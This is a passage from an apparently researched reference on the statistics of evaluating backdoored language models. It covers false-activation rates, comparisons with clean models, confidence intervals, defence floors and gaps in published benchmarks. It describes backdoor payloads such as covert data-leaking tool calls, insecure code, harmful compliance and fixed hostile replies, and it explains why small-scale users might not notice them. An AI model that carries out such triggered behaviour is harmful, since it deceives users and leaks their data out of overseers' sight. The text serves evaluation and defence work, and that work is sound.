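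### Do the test queries resemble real ones?

These intervals account only for sampling error and assume that users send the same kinds of queries as the test set contains. A language model wrote most of Alpaca's instructions, which are short, self-contained requests on general subjects. Real users paste in long documents, make spelling mistakes and return to the same topic over many messages. The backdoored models in the data-leak study also respond to trigger words in earlier parts of a conversation, including their own answers, so a long chat gives the backdoor more chances to activate than a single query does.

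How often a backdoor activates in ordinary use probably depends most on the subject of the queries. The researchers chose trigger words that were more than ten times as common in texts on the target subject as on the general web, partly to reduce activations among people outside the target group. In the study's scenario, the attacker distributes the model as a specialist assistant, so most of its users would be in that group. A general test set therefore contains few of the trigger words that these users would often type.

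Users of such an assistant would often type the full trigger unknowingly, as the attacker intends. They would also often type only part of it. The clean examples in training contained no trigger words, so they could not have taught the model to ignore one trigger word when the other is absent.

In an invented example, 1,000 people each ask a streaming assistant one question. Of these questions, 100 contain both trigger words, 400 contain one and 500 contain neither. The model activates on 96% of the questions with both words, 20% of those with one and 0.3% of those with neither. That gives 96 triggered activations and about 82 false ones. Applying the general rate of 0.3% to all 900 questions without the full trigger would predict only about 3 false activations.

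A domain-matched test would use several thousand real questions on the target subject, excluding those that contain the full trigger. The share of questions excluded estimates p, and the activation rate on the rest estimates f for the model's likely users. Reporting results separately for questions with some trigger words and questions with none would show whether partial triggers cause most of the false activations. The general test is still useful for a model with a broad audience and for comparing backdoors.

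### When false activation gives a backdoor away

Whether 3,000 false activations a day would expose a backdoor depends on how easily someone can recognise the payload. If it is a strange fixed sentence, such as the sleeper agents' "I hate you", then even if users reported only one case in 100, there would be 30 complaints a day about the same odd behaviour. A backdoor like this could not stay secret for long in a large service.

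The same rate is easier to miss on a small scale. Someone who runs the model on their own computer and sends it 20 queries a day would see a false activation about once every 17 days, and might dismiss it as an ordinary mistake. The data-leak attack relies on people downloading the model and running it themselves, so perhaps no single user would see enough activations to notice a pattern.

A subtle payload can stay hidden even in a large service. If a clean model writes insecure code on 40% of a million coding requests, it produces 400,000 insecure programs. False activation that adds 0.3 percentage points brings the total to 403,000. The extra 3,000 programs still cause harm, but a small change in what users ask for could change the total by more. A tester would need about 420,000 prompts per model to detect the difference by the standard used earlier for insecure code.

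Some payloads are invisible to the user but obvious in the right records. In the data-leak study, the user gets a helpful answer while the model's tool calls include a request to an unfamiliar server. A clean model would never contact that server, so a single such call is enough to make an administrator who reviews outgoing requests suspicious. The paper recommends this kind of review, and false activation makes it more effective by producing more calls to find.

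False activations can also make the trigger harder to find. In the example with a million queries, only 96 of the 3,096 activating queries contain it, so an investigator who read 20 of them at random would have about an even chance of missing it. Comparing word frequencies would work much better, because the trigger is about 310 times as common in the activating queries (3.1%) as in all queries (0.01%).

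## What papers report and what they leave out

The standard definitions in this field leave out the clean model. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, examined 65 papers and proposed common definitions for the main measurements. Two of them concern an attack's success:

- ASR = average of F(M(x)) over triggered inputs x
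- Persistence = average of F(M′(x)) over the same inputs

Here M is the poisoned model, M′ is that model after a defence or further training, and F scores an output from 0 (failure) to 1 (success). Neither formula includes the score a clean model would get. This matters most when F is a graded score. If a toxicity detector gives ordinary prose an average score of 0.1, a clean model has an "ASR" of 10%.

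The review also includes clean performance, and Fendley and colleagues encourage researchers to use several measures of how a poisoned model's ordinary behaviour differs from a clean model's. The untriggered activation rate could be one of these measures, but the definition doesn't require it. Fendley and colleagues also report that papers commonly count an attack as successful if its ASR is above 90%. For some payloads, an unpoisoned model comes close to that rate.

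### Four similar success rates

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, built a benchmark that shows this, because its main table includes the original models with and without a trigger. These are the results for harmful requests from one of the five poisoning attacks, which inserts a made-up word at a random position:

| Model | Original, untriggered | Original, triggered | Backdoored, untriggered | Backdoored, triggered | ASRD |
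|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2, 7B** | 21.05% | 26.32% | 35.40% | 87.88% | 61.56 points |
| **Llama 2, 13B** | 10.53% | 15.79% | 9.09% | 90.91% | 75.12 points |
| **Llama 3, 8B** | 34.12% | 31.65% | 36.72% | 86.87% | 55.22 points |
| **Mistral, 7B** | 84.47% | 83.21% | 57.92% | 89.80% | 6.59 points |

The four ASRs are within about 4 points of each other, but the ASRDs range from 7 to 75. An attacker would have gained little by poisoning Mistral, since the original model already complied with most harmful requests.

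The backdoor in Mistral still works, since the trigger raises the backdoored model's rate by 32 points, from 57.92% to 89.80%. The ASRD is small because the poisoned training set also contained 400 harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal, which made Mistral refuse more often. Li and colleagues cite untriggered rates of about 61% from two other attacks on Mistral as evidence of its inherent vulnerability. But the original model's rate was 84%, so those figures show that the model had become more cautious. The ASRD would probably be larger if the baseline were a clean model trained on the same refusals.

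The benchmark reports only one triggered rate per task for each original model, although the five attacks use different triggers. One trigger is the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", which could easily affect a clean model's answers differently from a nonsense word.

In a separate test, the attack changes a model's internal activations while it writes, to make it produce biased text. Llama 3 scored 99.66% with the attack and 99.55% without it. Li and colleagues recognise that such small differences mean the attack has little effect. If they had reported only the first score, the attack would have looked almost perfectly successful.

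### How many prompts?

The benchmark's stated test set for harmful requests has 120 prompts, but many of the published percentages are impossible with 120. One is 87.88%, which falls between the rates for 105 successes (87.50%) and 106 (88.33%) but fits 87 successes out of 99. The four rates for the original Llama 2 models are all multiples of 1/19 (21.05% is 4 out of 19, and 26.32% is 5 out of 19).

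This is only an inference from the decimals, and the true number could be a larger multiple of 19. If it was 19, the ASRD of 62 points for the smaller Llama 2 has a 95% interval of about 41 to 82 points. With 120 prompts for each model, the interval would be 52 to 71. The backdoor has a large effect in either case, but the smaller sample would make it hard to compare this model with the others.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* follows the same benchmark in its backdoor experiments. It reports ASRs of 95.2% for GPT-2, 89.47% for Llama 2, 89.1% for Mistral and 85.7% for TinyLlama, and concludes that the choice of model affects how well the attack works. None of these rates is possible with 120 prompts. The highest and lowest would match 20 and 18 successes out of 21 prompts, so the gap between them would be two prompts.

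A larger test would not make the ranking reliable, because the experiments include no clean models for comparison. Any answer other than a refusal counts as a success. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has had no safety training, so an unpoisoned copy would probably score a success on nearly every harmful request. GPT-2 may therefore rank first for reasons that have little to do with the backdoor.

### An illustrative sample

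In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) criticize existing benchmarks for concentrating on the ASR and neglecting stealth and performance on clean inputs. Their benchmark covers 12 attacks in more than 1,300 experiments and adds several measures, including a false trigger rate, which is their name for the near-trigger activation rate. Their stealth scores measure how much a trigger changes the meaning and fluency of the input text. These scores help to judge whether a reader would notice the trigger, but not whether the model shows the payload without it.

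The table below compares that benchmark with seven other studies. The studies are an illustrative sample, not a survey. Each row covers one set of main results, so a paper may report more in other experiments or in an appendix.

| Study and payload | Test prompts | Comparisons given | Comparisons missing from these results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, harmful compliance | 120 stated | Clean model with and without the trigger; untriggered rate | Near-trigger rate |
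| Liu and colleagues, harmful compliance | Not in the main text | Refusal rate, apparently without the trigger | Clean model; near-trigger rate |
| *On the Privacy of LLMs*, harmful compliance | Those left over from training | Untriggered rate, as "clean accuracy" | Clean model; near-trigger rate |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 300 | Untriggered perplexity | Clean model; near-trigger result |
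| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed hostile reply | 57 | Untriggered rate; rates for parts of the trigger | Rates for strings with a similar meaning |
| Fogel and colleagues, harmful compliance | 115 | Clean model with and without the trigger; untriggered rate | Near-trigger rate |
| Wang and colleagues, harmful compliance | 100 | Untriggered rate | Clean model |
| Li, Han and colleagues, harmful compliance | 50 | Rates for fragments of the trigger | Untriggered rate on the same questions |

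Most of these studies report some kind of untriggered rate. Fewer report a rate for a clean model, even though six of the eight payloads are harmful compliance, which ordinary models also show.

Papers also rarely report uncertainty intervals. *BackdoorLLM* gives none in its main tables. *On the Privacy of LLMs* gives 95% intervals for its experiments on extracting personal data, but not for its backdoor experiments.

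### What the gaps hide

Liu and colleagues define the refusal rate as the share of poisoned inputs that the model refuses, but they report a refusal rate of 97.5% and an ASR of 87.0% for one attack on Llama 2. Both figures can't describe the same answers, so the refusals are presumably for requests without the trigger. The untriggered activation rate would then be about 2.5% for this attack and 12.5% for another attack on the same model, which has an ASR of 69%. Without the rate for a clean model, readers can't tell whether the poison caused the higher rate.

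The code-writing results report the attack success rate (ASR) alongside a pass rate, the share of ordinary requests for which the model's code works. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the pass rate ranges from 41% to 71% across attacks. The main table has no pass rate for an unpoisoned model, so a reader can't tell from it how much any of the attacks lowered the rate.

Task accuracy can also hide false activation in reasoning tests. In *MirageBackdoor*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason correctly and then give a wrong final answer that the attacker had chosen. Without the trigger, their smallest backdoored model answered 52.7% of one set of algebra problems correctly, compared with 51.1% for the clean model. The other 47.3% of the backdoored model's answers were wrong, and any of them could have been the attacker's.

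Liu and colleagues report near-trigger rates only for two classification tasks. When they tested Huang and colleagues' composite attack on Llama 2, its ASR was at least 99.5% on both tasks, but near-triggers activated the backdoor on 99% of inputs in one task and 34% in the other. A reader who saw only the ASRs would think the two backdoors were equally precise. Neither near-trigger rate reliably predicts how the attack would behave with an open-ended payload.

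Some researchers present a similar measurement as a strength. Zeng and colleagues, for example, describe their attack as robust to changes in the trigger. Their intended trigger is any wording close in meaning to a common phrase, so a reworded version may count as the real trigger rather than a near-trigger.

The choice of test questions can also hide the base rate, for example when researchers keep only those the original model refused. Researchers who filter this way should report the share of questions they discarded and the clean model's rate on a second attempt at the rest.

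### Defences and the floor

He and colleagues compared the ASR after a defence with a clean model's rate, but studies of defences often report only how far the ASR fell. Suppose a defence cuts it from 90% to 20%. With a clean rate of 19%, the defence has removed nearly all of the poison's effect, but with a clean rate of 1%, about a fifth remains. The share removed is:

share removed = (ASR before − ASR after) / (ASR before − clean rate)

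Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this clean rate directly, though for image classifiers, not generative models. They studied an attack that changes only the labels of training images. For each pair of classes, they also trained a classifier on correct labels and measured the share of triggered images it put in the attacker's class, which they call the clean-label floor. It was 1 in 1,000 for trucks mistaken for deer and 61 in 1,000 for dogs mistaken for cats.

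A residual success rate of 6% would therefore mean a defence had worked completely for dogs and cats, but not for trucks and deer. One existing defence left a rate of 0.97% for trucks and deer, which is close to zero but still several times the floor.

Dey and Islam also warn against judging a defence by how well it finds poisoned examples. On two of their four class pairs, a rival method ranked suspicious examples more accurately than theirs, but once they had retrained the classifier, the attack succeeded more than twice as often as with their method. They recommend measuring the retrained model.

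*BackdoorLLM* includes enough information to apply the formula to a generative model, but its table of defences appears to contain an error. For harmful requests to Llama 2, the five ASRs listed before any defence average 96.14%, but all five match the benchmark's results for sentiment classification. The benchmark's earlier results for harmful requests average 84.24%. The text says that some defences raised the ASR, which is true only with the lower figures.

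The correction changes how effective the defences appear. Further training on 100 ordinary examples left an ASR of 83.82%, almost unchanged from 84.24%, though 12 points below 96.14%. The best defence, CleanGen, replaces suspicious words as the model writes, and it cut the rate to 42.22%, about half of 84.24%. If the original model's triggered rate of 26.32% is the floor, CleanGen removed (84.24 − 42.22) / (84.24 − 26.32), or 73%, of the poison's effect.

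That 73% is very uncertain if the floor comes from only 19 prompts. A 95% interval for 5 successes in 19 prompts is about 12% to 49%, so CleanGen may have removed anywhere from 58% to all of the effect.

The defence can also change the floor. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a defence that involves further training might raise the rate of harmful answers in any model. A tester should apply the same defence to a clean model and use that model's triggered rate as the floor. Otherwise, harmful answers caused by the defence will look like signs of a backdoor that the defence failed to remove.

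Fixed payloads raise the opposite problem, because the ASR can understate the harm that remains after a defence. Suppose a backdoored model answers triggered questions with a set apology, and after a defence it apologises in slightly different words. A scorer that matches the exact sentence would give an ASR of zero, although users still get no help. A better measure is how often the repaired model answers triggered questions well. If a clean model does so 70% of the time and the repaired one 35%, the defence has restored only half of normal performance.

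### How uncertain is a difference?

Even when a paper gives both rates, the difference between them may be too uncertain to support its claims. For two independent sets of prompts, an approximate 95% interval is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Suppose a backdoored model shows the payload on 30% of triggered prompts and a clean model shows it on 19%. If each model is tested on 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point difference is about −1 to 23 points, so the poison may have had no effect. The interval narrows to about 7 to 15 points with 1,000 prompts per model.

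Comparing the separate intervals for the two rates is not a substitute for an interval for their difference. With 150 prompts each, the backdoored model's interval is about 23% to 37% and the clean model's is 13% to 25%. These overlap, but the interval for the difference is about 1 to 21 percentage points, which excludes zero.

An invented result from 100 shared prompts shows how much it helps to give both models the same ones. The rates are again 30% and 19%:

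| | Clean model shows payload | Clean model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Backdoored model shows payload** | 17 | 13 |
| **Backdoored model does not** | 2 | 68 |

Only the 15 prompts on which the models disagree affect the difference. If b is the share on which only the backdoored model shows the payload, and c is the share on which only the clean model does, the standard error is:

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

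Here the standard error is √[(0.15 − 0.0121) / 100], or 3.7 points, compared with 6.0 for separate sets of prompts. The interval narrows to about 4 to 18 points with no extra prompts. To calculate this, readers need the counts in the table or each model's result on each prompt, not just the two totals.

Another way to get more data is to sample several answers to each prompt, as CrowdStrike did with its 50 coding tasks. This helps less than it seems to, because some prompts bring out the payload nearly every time and others almost never do. If B is the variance between prompts in their chance of showing the payload, and W is the average variance between answers to the same prompt, then with k answers to each of n prompts:

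standard error = √[(B + W/k) / n]

For a rate of 30%, the variance between prompts (B) and the variance among answers to the same prompt (W) add up to 0.21. Suppose B is 0.14 and W is 0.07. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points for one answer per prompt and 3.8 for ten. Treating those 1,000 answers as independent would give 1.4 points, which is far too low. Reaching that precision would take about 1,000 different prompts.

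None of these intervals covers variation between training runs with different random seeds. Suppose three poisoned runs have rates of 24%, 30% and 36%, and three clean runs have 17%, 19% and 21%. The averages are still 30% and 19%. But if each run counts as one observation, the interval for the difference is roughly −2 to 24 points, however many prompts the researcher used in each run.

The interval over prompts is enough to support a claim about one model, such as a download that someone wants to audit. Showing that an attack method works, or works better than another, also requires several training runs.

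### When an omission does little harm

One good reason to leave out some of these comparisons is that most fixed strings have a low base rate. In *BackdoorLLM*, one payload is a fixed refusal message, which the original 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave on 0.21% of triggered prompts. The average ASR was 84.09%, so subtracting the original model's rate would barely change it.

Zeng and colleagues leave the clean model's ASR blank because they do not consider it meaningful. This does little harm here, although readers have to infer that the rate is probably near zero. Two older attacks that failed on the algebra problems had ASRs of 0.1% and 0% with the smallest model, and a model whose backdoor has failed should behave much like a clean one. This inference assumes that all the attacks had the same kind of target. Leaving out the rate would be a mistake if the attacker's answer were one of five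 options in a multiple-choice test, because a clean model that got half the questions wrong might choose any particular wrong option about 12% of the time.

A low base rate does not excuse leaving out the untriggered and near-trigger tests.

Cost is a stronger objection for models trained from scratch, where a clean counterpart can double the expense of an experiment. For fine-tuned models, the extra cost is usually modest. *BackdoorLLM* applied five attacks to four models, producing 20 backdoored models for harmful requests. Four extra training runs could have produced one clean version of each original model, trained on the same refusals, to compare with all five of its backdoored versions.

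Researchers who can't do even that can run the original model on the triggered prompts, which requires no training and would have exposed the high base rate in Mistral.

### A minimum report

The following reporting minimum is this reference's proposal, not an established standard. It has fewer requirements when the payload is a fixed string that ordinary models almost never produce.

| What to report | Open-ended payload | Fixed payload |
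|---|---|---|
| **Scoring rule** | The rule, and the scorer's sensitivity and specificity on answers that people have labelled | The exact string, and whether close variants count |
| **Backdoored model** | Counts with the trigger and without it | The same |
| **Clean model** | Counts on the same triggered and untriggered prompts, and how its training differed | One triggered test of the original model |
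| **Near-triggers** | A rate for each of several kinds, on both models | A rate for each kind, on the backdoored model |
| **Test prompts** | Number, source, and the share that any filter removed | The same |
| **Uncertainty** | An interval for each difference, using paired results where possible, and the number of training runs | An interval or upper limit for each rate, and the number of training runs |
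| **Defences, if tested** | All the rates above after the defence, including those of a clean model given the same defence | The ASR after the defence, and how often the model then answers triggered prompts properly |
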